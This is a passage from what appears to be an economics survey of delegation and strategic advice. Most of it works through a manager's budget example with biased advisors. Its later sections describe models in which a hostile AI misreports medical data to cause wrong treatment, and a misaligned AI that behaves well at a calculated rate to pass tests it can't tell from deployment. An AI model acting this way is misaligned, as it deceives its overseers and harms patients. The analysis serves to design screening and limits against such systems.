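Both claims hold in the running example. For the first, suppose a head with a bias of 0.2 works under his best cap, 0.8, and the manager replaces him with a head whose bias is 0.1. In states below 0.6, she now overspends by 0.1 instead of 0.2. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the new head chooses a budget below the cap, closer to what the projects merit. Above 0.7, nothing changes. The manager therefore gains even before she adjusts the cap, however likely each state is.

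The second claim needs more assumptions. For an informed agent, Ball and Gao derive it from the familiar condition that the density of the state doesn't fall too steeply.

In the standard political models, including the one in David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's book *Delegating Powers* (1999), a legislature prefers the agency whose preferences are closest to its own, provided the agency can carry out its chosen policy without error. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion, and surprisingly many depend on uncertainty being the same whichever policy is chosen. The running example also makes that assumption, since the manager is equally unsure what the projects merit no matter how much she spends.

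Empirical researchers have used divided government, in which different parties control the legislature and the executive, as a sign of greater bias. According to Anesi and Seidmann, data that John Huber and Charles Shipan published in 2002 support the ally principle, but Craig Volden's evidence from the same year doesn't.

### Only a few possible states

Suppose the projects can merit only 0, 5 or 10 million dollars, each with the same probability. A theorem in the revised paper, Anesi and Seidmann's *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2011), gives the best list for each bias:

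| Bias b | Permitted budgets | Variance of the chosen budget | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.1, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.169 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.167 |

A head who wants 2.5 million too much gets the same freedom as one who wants 1 million too much. The next budget up is too large to tempt him, as with honest advice when there are only three states. The manager gets what she wants in every state, so a better aligned head could not improve on that.

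At b = 0.4, a head with worthless projects wants 4 million and would take 5 million over nothing. The manager therefore raises the two lower options to 1 and 7 million, which are equally far from 4 million. She also has to permit 11 million, more than any project merits, because a head whose projects merit 5 million wants 9 million and would choose 10 million over 7 million. Neither this list nor the original contains the other, so the second claim doesn't apply to them. If discretion is measured by how much the chosen budget varies, the more biased head has slightly more of it.

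The first claim still holds, because the manager's loss never falls as the bias rises. Large increases in bias also reduce discretion as expected, by removing options and narrowing the gap between the highest and lowest. With T equally spaced states, the list of options loses its top item each time the bias grows by another 1/(2(T − 1)). Between those points, a small increase only shifts the list upwards. These steps in bias are 0.25 wide with three states and 0.005 wide with 101. As T grows, the list approaches the familiar interval with a cap.

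Anesi and Seidmann illustrate the case of few states with a murder trial. The evidence may clear the defendant, prove his guilt, or show that there was a murder but leave his part in it doubtful. A jury too keen to reach a verdict might compromise on manslaughter in the third case, so the judge allows a conviction only for an offence the jurors agree was committed.

### Agents who react too much or too little

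The ally principle can also fail when the agent's bias changes with the state. As Anesi and Seidmann note, Alonso and Matouschek showed that a principal may then give a better aligned agent less discretion, to make his decisions more responsive.

The cautious head from an earlier section wants 1/3 + s/3, and his best list contains only 2.5 and 7.5 million. An excitable head wants 1.7s − 0.35 instead. Both agree with the manager when the state is 0.5. In every other state the excitable head is slightly further from her, because his ideal differs from hers by 0.7 times the distance between the state and 0.5, while the cautious head's differs by 0.67 times that distance.

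The manager should nevertheless let the excitable head choose anything between 1.46 and 8.54 million, a range that includes both of the cautious head's options. Her loss is 0.0071 with the excitable head and 0.0208 with the cautious one, so both claims fail. A floor and a cap are enough to stop the excitable head from overreacting, but they can't make the cautious head react more, so the best she can do is make him choose between two distant budgets. If she had to delegate without limits, she would prefer the cautious head, because her loss would be 0.0370 with him and 0.0408 with the excitable head.

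### Agents who must first find out

An agent who shares the manager's preferences exactly may still deserve less than full discretion if he starts out uninformed and has to investigate. Dezsö Szalay showed this in 2005 with a model in which effort raises the probability e that the agent learns the state. If his investigation fails, he learns nothing.

With full freedom, an unbiased head who doesn't know the state picks 0.5 and loses 0.0833 on average. Suppose the manager forbids budgets between 0.4 and 0.6. The head now loses 0.0933 on average if he doesn't learn the state and 0.0007 if he does. Learning it therefore reduces his loss by 0.0927 instead of 0.0833, so he investigates harder. If he would have learned the state 60 percent of the time without the gap, the manager benefits once the gap raises that to about 65 percent.

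Ball and Gao restate Szalay's condition for a gap to be worthwhile as

c′(e₀)/c″(e₀) > 1 − e₀,

where c is the cost of effort and e₀ is the effort he makes with full freedom. The left side measures how strongly his effort responds to a larger reward for knowing. The right side is the probability that he fails, in which case the gap hurts the manager as well.

A small bias lets her punish his ignorance while losing less herself. If a head has a bias of 0.03, she can move the whole list up by 0.03, so that the gap runs from 0.43 to 0.63. His incentives are then the same as the unbiased head's. When he fails to learn the state, he is indifferent between the two edges of the gap and picks 0.43, which is 0.07 from the 0.5 she would choose, compared with 0.10 for the unbiased head. If he learns the state 70 percent of the time, she gains 0.0015 from his better choices when he is ignorant and loses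 0.0006 from his biased choices when he is informed.

Ball and Gao prove that with squared losses and a symmetric distribution, the principal prefers an agent with some small bias to an unbiased one whenever the condition above holds. The first claim then fails, but only slightly. In their main example, the best bias never exceeds about 0.045, while delegating to an informed agent is worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5. Near the point where the principal benefits most, the best bias raises her payoff by only about 0.0007 compared with no bias.

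The principal may also loosen limits to encourage the agent to investigate. Ball and Gao find that when the agent's bias is small, the cap should be higher than it would be for an informed agent, because the freedom to choose high actions is part of the reward for investigating. If investigating is very costly, the best list of permitted actions may even include one that both the principal and the agent consider too high in every state. The agent takes it only when the state is very high, and the prospect of doing so gives him a further reason to investigate.

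### Disagreement as a motive for research

In the models so far, the adviser and the decision maker want different things but agree about how likely each state is. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) reverses this: both want the decision to match the state, but they disagree about how likely each state is. The adviser can spend effort looking for evidence, which he can hide but not falsify, and the decision maker keeps the right to decide.

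Suppose the manager expects the projects to merit 5 million on average and the head expects 6 million. Counting 10 million as 1, each puts the variance at 0.083. Any evidence the head finds reveals exactly how much the projects merit. If he finds none, she spends 5 million, and he expects a loss equal to the variance plus 0.1², or 0.093. A head who shared her opinion would expect a loss of only 0.083. The head who disagrees has more to gain from evidence because he expects it to prove him right. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive.

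If she delegates, the extra motive disappears. Without evidence he spends 6 million, which he thinks is right on average, and his expected loss returns to 0.083. Che and Kartik conclude that the decision maker must keep authority to benefit from a difference of opinion. Their result is therefore an exception to the first claim and does not support giving dissenters more discretion.

A difference in preferences doesn't create the same motive. A head with a bias of b expects evidence to make the manager's decisions more accurate, but he doesn't expect it to move them towards his own ideal on average. The evidence reduces his loss by 0.083, whatever his bias.

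When evidence is imperfect, disagreement also has a drawback, because the adviser hides findings that contradict his opinion. The decision maker expects this and takes silence as a sign that he may have found such evidence, which gives the adviser another reason to look for evidence he can show her. Che and Kartik find that when their opinions differ slightly, the loss from hidden evidence is negligible compared with the gain from his extra effort, so her best choice is an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little.

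Hiding information is less of a problem if the adviser can choose exactly what to learn. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) shows that a biased adviser passes on everything he learns if he pays for each extra detail and doesn't choose at random what to study. This is because he would have saved money by not collecting anything he meant to hide.

### When effort changes the state

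An agent's work often affects the facts he later responds to. In Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon's *Delegation with Endogenous States* (2024), a manager opens a new branch, and the harder he works, the more customers it is likely to attract. He and the chief executive agree on how many people to hire for any given number of customers. They disagree only about how hard he should work, because the effort burdens only him.

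With full freedom, the branch manager makes no effort, since he can match the staff to a quiet branch as easily as to a busy one. The chief executive should therefore set a minimum number of employees, so that he works to avoid running a large branch with few customers. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1 without effort, and an effort of e moves the whole range up by e but lowers his payoff by 0.1e². With a minimum of 0.4, he chooses an effort of 0.2. The minimum then forces him to hire too many people in the lowest fifth of states, and this mismatch causes an average loss of 0.0027.

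The best limit on the agent's discretion depends on how effort affects the state. If effort lowers the state, the principal should set a ceiling. If it makes extreme states less likely, she should set both a floor and a ceiling. If it makes them more likely, as when an official tries something new instead of adapting an old project, it can be best to rule out intermediate actions. Gerardi and colleagues also find that inducing more effort sometimes calls for more discretion, because harder work changes which states can occur.

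### The uncertainty principle

The *uncertainty principle*, a companion to the ally principle, concerns what the principal doesn't know. In one version, she gives the agent more discretion when the state is riskier. In the other, a riskier state raises the value to her of delegating relative to deciding alone.

Both versions hold when all states in a range of width w are equally likely and the range widens evenly around its middle. The head effectively chooses within a range of w − 2b, and delegation with the best cap reduces the manager's loss by

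w²/12 − b² + 4b³/(3w).

With b = 0.1, widening the range from 0.5 to 1 increases the head's room from 3 to 8 million dollars and the value of delegation from 0.0135 to 0.0747. Under full delegation, the second version holds for any distribution because extra risk raises only the loss from deciding alone. Anesi and Seidmann report that Holmström proved the first version for squared losses in his model and found that it can fail otherwise.

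They also show that the second version can fail when there are finitely many states. For example, suppose b = 0.4 and the projects merit 0, 3.33, 6.67 or 10 million with equal probability. The best list is 2, 6 and 8.67 million, which reduces the manager's loss from 0.1389 to 0.0422. Replacing the two lowest states with their average, 1.67 million, removes some of the risk. She can then offer just 2.33 and 9 million, which reduces her loss from 0.1250 to 0.0183. Delegation is worth at least 0.1067 in the safer situation and only 0.0967 in the riskier one.

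The better informed head's extra knowledge hurts the manager. A head whose projects merit 3.33 million wants 7.33 million, so he would take 9 million over 2.33 million. A head who can't tell such projects from worthless ones accepts 2.33 million. Even with the original four states, the manager loses less with the less informed head (0.0322 instead of 0.0422), and she would still prefer him if his bias were 0.45. In Anesi and Seidmann's view, evidence that political appointees know less than career officials therefore doesn't prove that politicians trade competence for loyalty.

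The uncertainty principle has more empirical support than the ally principle. Anesi and Seidmann cite Volden, who found strong support for the uncertainty principle, and a 2007 study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that firms in riskier environments were more likely to decentralise decisions.

### Which exceptions are robust

The exception that arises when there are few possible states depends most on how the problem is modelled. It largely disappears once the possible states are close together, and it never gives the principal a reason to appoint a more biased agent. It matters mainly where cases fall into a few distinct types, as they may for a jury.

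The exception for agents who overreact or underreact is more robust. It appears with squared losses and equally likely states, and it requires only that the disagreement varies across states, which is surely common. A principal who judges candidates by how far their wishes are from hers on average can pick the wrong one.

The case for restricting an ignorant agent's moderate options is also fairly robust. Ball and Gao cite a 2018 model by Aggey Semenov in which the agent can't influence whether he learns the state, and the best list of permitted options still leaves out those close to what he would choose if ignorant. But the argument relies on a real chance that he learns little or nothing. The further result that a biased agent can be better than an unbiased one also requires his effort to respond strongly to incentives, and the gain in the worked example is tiny. Che and Kartik's case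 for dissenting advisers depends on a disagreement about facts, since a slight difference in preferences alone need not benefit the decision maker. They assume that the adviser can hide evidence but not falsify it. They call this assumption stark, but argue that their main insights survive if he can manipulate evidence in other ways.

An agent can agree with the principal about every decision and still need limits, because he alone bears the burden of the work. This result from Gerardi and colleagues holds more generally than any particular floor or ceiling in their model, but to choose the right limit, the principal must know how the agent's effort changes the state. The ally principle is safest for comparing agents who are equally well informed, need no extra motivation, and each differ from the principal by the same amount in every state.

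## What if the principal does not know how biased the agent is?

A cap of 9 million dollars suits a head whose bias is 0.1, but the manager can only choose it if she knows his bias. A moderate mistake about the bias increases her loss only slightly. If his bias is really 0.2, her average loss is 0.0310 with the 9 million dollar cap, compared with 0.0293 under the best cap for that bias. Uncertainty about the bias has a larger effect on advice, and sometimes improves it.

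### Advice from someone who may lean either way

Suppose the head wants to spend either 2.5 million more than the manager does or 2.5 million less, with equal probability, and only he knows which. If she knew the direction, his advice would be worthless, because with a bias that large the only equilibrium is babbling. If she doesn't know it, there is an equilibrium in which she spends 3.125 million when he says "low" and 6.875 million when he says "high".

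The halfway point between these budgets is 0.5. A head who wants more says "high" when the state is above 0.25, and a head who wants less says it only when the state is above 0.75. Averaged over both kinds of head, the state after "high" is 0.6875, so the manager's response to it is the best one. Her loss is 0.0482, compared with 0.0833 if she knew the direction. The head's average loss also falls, from 0.1458 to 0.0638.

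When the manager knows that the head exaggerates upwards, she responds less to "high", so he says it in even more states. Here the corrections for the two possible heads cancel, so the exaggeration stops growing. For any b below 1/2, the two budgets are 1/4 + b² and 3/4 − b², and her loss is 1/12 − (1/4 − b²)².

| Size of bias | Advice, direction known | Advice, direction hidden (two messages) | Full delegation | Floor of b and cap of 1 − b |
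|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0257 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0392 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0482 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0577 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

In the running example, full delegation always beat informative advice when the principal knew the agent's bias, but when the principal does not know its direction, advice is better once the bias is above about 0.2. Dessein recognised this limit to his result. Gao (2019) recalls in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory* that Dessein's argument depends on the bias being systematic and predictable, and that a principal who fears extreme actions may do better with imprecise advice.

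The last column shows that a manager who can commit to limits doesn't need to know which way the head is biased. A head who wants more never chooses a budget below b, so the floor doesn't affect him, and the cap is the one she would have set if she had known his bias. The same holds in reverse for a head who wants less.

John Morgan and Phillip Stocken examined a different kind of uncertainty in 2003. Their advisor, such as a stock analyst, is either unbiased or biased upwards. If the manager took exact high figures at face value, biased heads would add b to theirs, so she has to discount all high figures, even those from unbiased heads. An unbiased head who expects this discount has to inflate his figure to get the right budget.

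### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many laws require advisors to reveal their interests. In the United States, investment advisors must reveal conflicts of interest and lobbyists must reveal their clients. In the example above, a law that made the head reveal the direction of his bias would hurt both him and the manager. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that both sides do better without disclosure in many such situations. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, summarise the results for advice on a single question: disclosure always hurts communication when the direction of the bias is uncertain, and can hurt it when only the size is uncertain.

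Disclosure can also backfire when the advisor can withhold evidence. Suppose the head sometimes has no evidence and stays silent. A manager who doesn't know whether he wants her to spend more or less infers little from his silence and spends about 5 million. If she knows that he wants more, she suspects that he is hiding bad news and spends less, which is a mistake whenever he has nothing to report. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) finds that disclosure hurts the decision maker when the bias is small.

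These results assume that people draw the right inferences from what they are told. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) also found, in six experiments, that disclosure can lower people's trust in advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to serve the interest the advisor has just revealed. But *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2013) found that advisors who must disclose conflicts of interest tend to avoid them when they can, a benefit that models with a fixed bias leave out.

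Known motives can also make advice credible when it covers several questions. Suppose the head wants as much money as possible for each of two projects, whatever they merit, and the projects' merits are uniform and independent. He can still say which is better. The manager then spends 6.67 million on that one and 3.33 million on the other, and since the total is always 10 million, he has no reason to lie. This works only because she knows that he favours neither project; if he secretly preferred the first, he would always name it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some informative advice is possible for any continuous preferences over two or more dimensions, as long as the decision maker knows them and they don't depend on the state. If the manager knows that the head values money for the first project four times as much as money for the second, his two messages are credible only if the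 one that gets the first project 1 million more also gets the second 4 million less. His advice therefore changes spending on the project he favours by less than it changes spending on the other.

### An enemy who tells the truth

A principal who deals with the same advisor repeatedly can learn about the advisor's bias from his record. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies an advisor who may be a friend who shares the principal's aims or an enemy who wants the opposite. An enemy may give accurate advice for a while to be believed later, when a lie does more damage.

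A two-period example shows when this is worthwhile. In each period the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the manager's loss is the squared distance between her decision and the state, multiplied by the stakes of that decision. She thinks the head is a friend with probability 0.8 and an enemy otherwise. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy gains whatever she loses. She learns the first state before she makes the second decision.

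In the last period, an enemy has no reason to protect his reputation. If the manager trusts the head with probability p above 1/2, the enemy lies. She then moves a fraction p of the way from the true state to the reported one, and he gains p² times the stakes. If she knows that he is an enemy, she ignores him and picks 0.5, which gives him only a quarter of the stakes.

Now let the stakes be 1 in the first period and 4 in the second. If the manager expects the truth in the first period, she follows the report exactly. If the enemy lies, he gets 1 immediately but is exposed and gets only 1 later, for a total of 2. If he tells the truth, he gets nothing now and 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 later, so he tells the truth.

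| Stakes (first, second) | Chance that an enemy lies first | Trust after a true first report | Manager's total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 83% | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 4, 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 |

In the top row, a true first report doesn't raise the manager's trust, because friends and enemies both give one. Starting with a small decision protects her in the first period but doesn't help her identify an enemy. When the stakes are equal, an enemy usually lies at once, so a true report is good evidence of friendship, but the few enemies who wait do more harm later.

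An enemy is certain to wait only if the later stakes exceed the earlier ones by a factor of 1/(p² − 1/4). The factor is 2.6 when p is 0.8 and 9.1 when p is 0.6, so an enemy has more reason to be patient when the principal trusts him more. Still, she benefits from accurate advice while he waits, and Sobel uses this to explain why long relationships can work without binding contracts.

The manager in this example learns the state whatever she does. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models people who delegate tasks to an AI system. In that model, a user sees how well the system did only if she delegated the task. A user who does the work herself avoids the risk of delegating but also learns less about whether to trust the system.

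### An honest advisor who lies

Stephen Morris showed in 2001 that concern for reputation can also lead an honest advisor to distort his advice. If biased advisors usually recommend one thing, an honest advisor who recommends it too will look biased, and the principal will listen to him less in future.

Suppose again that the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half of all heads share the manager's aims, and the other half want as much money as possible and always say "high". For simplicity, biased heads think only about the present decision, and the manager never learns the state, as in Gao's version of the problem. If the heads who share her aims tell the truth, she spends 2/3 after "high" and nothing after "low". Her estimate of the probability that the head shares her aims falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after "high" and rises to 1 after "low".

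When the state is 1, an honest head who says "high" loses 1/9 because the manager discounts his report. If he says "low", he loses 1 because a good project gets nothing. The lie adds 0.89 to his loss now, but it restores the manager's full trust, which reduces his loss on the next decision by 0.08 if the stakes are the same. He will lie if the next decision is more than about 11 times as important as this one. Once the manager expects such lies, she can no longer rely on "low" either, although both of them want the right budget.

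Gao compares advice and delegation in a two-period model of this kind. In the last period, the principal should keep the decision. If budgets run from 0 to 1 and half of all heads are biased, she loses 0.25 by delegating, because a biased head spends the maximum, but only 0.17 by asking for advice. In the first period, she should delegate if she is confident enough that the head is honest. A head who sets the budget himself can show his honesty to varying degrees, whereas the only informative reports in Gao's model are "high" and "low". She should keep control if her trust is low, because an honest head would then have to make extreme choices to distinguish himself from a biased one.

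### Rules that don't depend on the bias

The manager can sometimes use a rule that works whatever the head's bias is. Alex Frankel studied such rules in 2014 for a principal who delegates many decisions and judges each rule by how it performs under the agent's worst possible preferences. Suppose the manager fixes ten budgets in advance, evenly spaced from 0.91 to 9.09 million, and asks the head to rank ten unrelated projects. The project ranked first gets the largest budget, the second gets the next largest, and so on.

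A head who wants 1 million extra for every project can't get it, because the ranking doesn't change the total. All he can do is match large budgets to good projects, as the manager would. The same is true of the cautious and excitable heads from the previous section, since they too want to spend more on better projects. If every project's state is uniform, her loss with n projects is

1/(6(n + 1)) per project.

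This is 0.0152 for ten projects and 0.0017 for a hundred. With ten projects, a manager who knew that the bias was 0.1 would do better with separate caps, where her loss is 0.0087 per project. With a hundred, the ranking beats separate caps, but her loss is still about twice the 0.0008 she gets from a cap on the total. However, the cap on the total relies on the head wanting the same extra amount for every project. The ranking prevents an excitable head from spreading the money too widely.

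For yes-or-no decisions, the corresponding rule is a *quota*. The manager tells the head to approve exactly five of ten projects and lets him choose which. If the projects arrive one at a time, each approval uses up one of the five.

Because both rules fix the total, they can't respond when all the projects are unusually good. They also fail if the head favours particular projects, such as a friend's, and they don't protect the manager against an enemy, who would rank the projects in reverse order.

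### Limiting what an unreliable AI can influence

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask what a principal can do when the agent may be an enemy of this kind. Their principal is a designer who must decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. An AI system knows how patients' attributes relate to their need for the treatment. The AI is either helpful or hostile, and the designer can't tell which. The designer limits which attributes the AI may use, rather than which actions it may choose.

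The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs treatment, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for not treating. The designer knows from historical data that 40 percent of patients need treatment, so without the AI the designer does best by treating nobody. Suppose the designer shows the AI an attribute that 40 percent of patients have. The AI reports how many patients with the attribute, and how many without it, need treatment, and the designer treats each group in which at least half do. The report is cheap talk, except that it must be consistent with 40 percent of all patients needing treatment.

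In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The designer treats them and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI is hostile and reports that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report fits the data. The designer treats the 60 percent, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6.

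A hostile AI has fewer options when the attribute is rarer. If only 19 percent of patients have it, the AI can still get those patients treated wrongly, but it can't get the other 81 percent treated, because even if all 40 percent of patients who need treatment were in that group, they would make up just under half of it (40 out of 81). At 21 percent this protection disappears, because the share could be 40 out of 79, which is just over half.

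| Patients the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None (*distrust point*) | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% (*hedge point*) | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 21% | 0.21 | −0.41 |
| 40% (*trust point*) | 0.40 | −0.60 |

Let α be the weight that the designer puts on the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading this weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned. The weighted payoff is 0.4 − α at the trust point, 0.2 − 0.4α at the hedge point and 0 at the distrust point. The designer should therefore choose the trust point if α is below 1/3, the hedge point if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the distrust point if α is above 1/2.

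When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, there is no hedge point. An attribute that singles out a share q of patients, up to the share who need treatment, gains q in the best case and loses q in the worst. For example, if 30 percent need treatment and the designer will accept wrong treatment of at most 10 percent, the AI may see an attribute that singles out one group of 10 percent, or several rarer groups that add up to that share. The data then protect the other 90 percent, since at most a third of them can need treatment. The designer doesn't know what the attributes mean, so the only safeguard is to limit how many patients they affect, which is why the best attributes pick out rare groups. But a designer who simply weighs the two cases doesn't need this compromise, and should choose full trust if α is below 1/2 and full distrust if it is above.

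Hospitals usually have separate data for different subgroups. Fudenberg and Liang describe one subgroup in which 65 percent of patients need treatment and another in which 52 percent do. By their formula, the designer should start to hedge when α reaches 0.125 in the first subgroup, but only when it reaches 0.48 in the second. Hedging in the second subgroup lets the AI influence only 4 percent of patients, which gives up almost all of the benefit.

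The designer can do better by choosing attributes that can prove a need for treatment but never rule it out. Suppose 20 percent of patients need treatment and α is 1/2, so that with unrestricted attributes the AI is worth nothing. Under this restriction, the best attribute singles out 10.6 percent of patients, all of whom may need treatment, and the designer knows that at least 10.6 percent of any group need it. A hostile AI can lose the designer only 0.083, because some of the patients it picks will need the treatment anyway, while a helpful one gains 0.106. The designer must reliably know how much an attribute could reveal, which may be hard for attributes nobody has studied.

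### Testing an AI that can't tell tests from real work

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies how a principal can find out which kind of AI it has. An enemy that knows it is being tested will behave well until the test is over, like the enemy in Sobel's model when the stakes are low at first. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests.

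In Chen and colleagues' model, the principal runs simulated tasks before deciding whether to deploy the AI on a real one. The AI knows how the procedure works, but it has *imperfect recall*, meaning it doesn't remember earlier tasks, and it can't tell a test from the real task. The principal can recognise good and bad behaviour in a test, but can't restrict the AI's options or punish it.

A misaligned AI then never gets deployed if it always behaves badly, but gains nothing from deployment if it always behaves well. Its best plan is to behave well some of the time, at the same rate in tests as in real work because it can't tell them apart. Suppose it gains as much from behaving badly on the real task as it loses from behaving well. If it has to pass all ten tests, it does best to behave well about 45 percent of the time, which gives it less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing.

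With enough tests, the principal can therefore screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly. If a misaligned AI values deployment highly, the principal may prefer to deploy it anyway, because it will behave well often enough to be useful. But deploying it works fully only if she can commit to a more lenient standard in advance. Screening doesn't need commitment. It also still works if the AI gets some clues about whether a task is real, provided that every clue also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability.

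An AI that remembers its earlier tasks can still be unsure whether its current task is a test if the principal picks the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this works only if she can commit to her plan. At some point the plan requires her to deploy the AI when a misaligned one would certainly behave badly, and if she doubts the AI enough to need the tests, she will not want to deploy it then.

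They acknowledge that the tasks with the most economic value may be the hardest to simulate or judge. A long-term plan, for example, is harder to check than a mathematical proof.

### Between friend and enemy

In both models, an AI system is either fully helpful or fully hostile, whereas the rest of this theory is about agents who want something slightly different from what the principal wants. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment as an open question. We can extend their example to show why it matters.

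Suppose an attribute divides patients into five equal groups, in which 100, 60, 40, 0 and 0 percent need treatment, so the total is still 40 percent. A helpful AI gets the first two groups treated, and the designer gains 0.24. A hostile AI claims that two thirds of each of the last three groups need treatment, and the designer loses 0.44. An AI that minds wrong treatment half as much as the designer does wants to treat any group in which more than a third need it, so it claims that two thirds of each of the first three groups need treatment. The designer then gains 0.20, only slightly less than with a helpful AI.

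A designer who treated this AI as equally likely to be helpful or hostile would expect a loss of 0.10 and would exclude it. The worst-case figure is still a valid upper limit on the harm from any AI, but it can be far too pessimistic about one that is nearly aligned. How closely aligned an AI needs to be also depends on what it knows and what it can do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) weighs these factors against the AI's values.

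Chen and colleagues consider a milder kind of misalignment, in which the AI would rather behave well than not be deployed. The principal can then get it to behave well every time, even if it remembers its earlier tasks. But their tests still sort behaviour into good and bad, and a small bias may not look bad in any single test.

Suppose the manager tests an AI that sets budgets, always wants 1 million too much, and acts in tests as it would in real work. If her own estimates of what a project merited are typically off by 3 million, she needs about 36 tests before the average excess is twice its standard error. For a bias of 0.1 million, she needs about 3,600. If she stops after 36 tests and delegates fully, her loss from the smaller bias is only 0.0001 per decision.

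## Can several biased advisors reveal more than one?

A manager who doubts what the division head tells her can also ask someone else. Whether this helps depends mainly on which way each advisor is biased.

### Two advisors who speak in turn

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this case in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). Both advisors know the state, the second hears what the first says, and then the manager decides.

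Suppose the head wants 1 million dollars more than the manager does and the sales director wants 2 million more. Krishna and Morgan proved that when two advisors lean the same way, the manager can learn no more from both than from the more moderate one alone. If both advisors preferred the higher budget in a state just below the boundary between two intervals, the first could claim the higher interval and the second would back him up. So at every boundary, at least one advisor must not prefer the higher budget. The head, whose bias is 0.1, meets this condition more easily, but even then each interval must be at least 0.4 longer than the one below it. The manager's loss is therefore at least 0.0308, as it was with the head alone.

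Suppose the sales director is replaced by a treasurer who wants 1 million less than the manager does. The head names a figure, the treasurer either accepts it or replaces it with one at least 2 million lower, and the manager adopts the resulting figure. Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, explains the reasoning behind such a rule, which Krishna and Morgan call a "self-serving belief". If the head's figure is right, the treasurer would gain from any cut of less than 2 million and lose from a larger one. The manager therefore ignores the smaller cuts, but if the treasurer proposes a larger one, she concludes that the head exaggerated.

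If the projects merit 5 million and the head claims 6 million, the treasurer cuts the figure to his preferred 4 million. If the head claims 5.5 million, the treasurer cuts it to 3.5 million. Either way, the head gets less than the 5 million he would have got by telling the truth.

The rule fails when the projects merit less than 2 million, because the treasurer then has no room to cut. In those states the head says "low" and the manager spends 1 million. Her average loss is 0.0007, compared with 0.0308 with one advisor and 0.0087 when she delegates with the best cap. Krishna and Morgan proved that she cannot learn every state if each advisor speaks only once.

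A round of rebuttal can close the remaining gap. In this example, the manager could keep the rule above for figures over 5 million and use another for lower figures:

1. The head names a figure.
2. The treasurer accepts it or names a lower one.
3. If the treasurer names a lower one, the head either concedes, and the manager spends the treasurer's figure, or insists. If he insists, she spends his original figure or 2 million more than the treasurer's, whichever is larger.

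Suppose the projects merit 1 million and the head claims 2 million, which is what he wants. The treasurer names 1 million. If the head insists, he gets 3 million, which is as far from his ideal as 1 million is, so he may as well concede. If the projects merit 2 million and the treasurer names 1 million, the head wants 3 million and gets it by insisting, so the treasurer would have done better to accept the head's honest claim of 2 million.

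### What to make of a contradiction

*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that, in theory, two advisors who report simultaneously can reveal everything, even if they lean the same way. When the reports differ, the manager believes the lower one. An advisor who exaggerates then changes nothing, and one who understates gets even less than he would have by telling the truth.

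This works only because of how the manager responds when the advisors disagree, which should never happen. Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, objects that such equilibria break down if there is even a tiny chance of error. Suppose each advisor occasionally misreads the state. When two otherwise honest reports differ, one of them is probably a mistake, and the manager can't tell which. Her best response is to spend the average. But then a head with a bias of 0.1 can add 0.2 to his figure, which raises the average by the 0.1 he wants.

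The treasurer's cuts raise a similar worry, so the loss of 0.0007 is a best case. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires equilibria to survive a broad class of beliefs about such errors. Under this requirement, advisors reveal only which interval the state lies in, as a single advisor does, and they cannot reveal the state fully however wide the range of states. Consulting advisors with small, opposite biases is still a good idea.

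### Two budgets instead of one

Contradictions need not arise if the decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002) showed that two advisors can then generally reveal everything, however large their conflicts of interest with the principal. Each advisor's answer affects the decision only in a direction in which he and the principal agree.

Suppose the manager sets one budget for equipment and another for staff, and the projects merit 5 million and 4 million. Whatever the state, the head wants 2 million more for equipment and 1 million more for staff. The treasurer wants 1 million more for equipment and 1 million less for staff. As vectors, their biases are (2, 1) and (1, −1). The manager asks

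- the head for D, the equipment budget minus the staff budget
- the treasurer for T, twice the equipment budget plus the staff budget.

She then spends (D + T)/3 on equipment and (T − 2D)/3 on staff. Honest answers are D = 1 and T = 14, which lead her to spend exactly 5 on equipment and 4 on staff.

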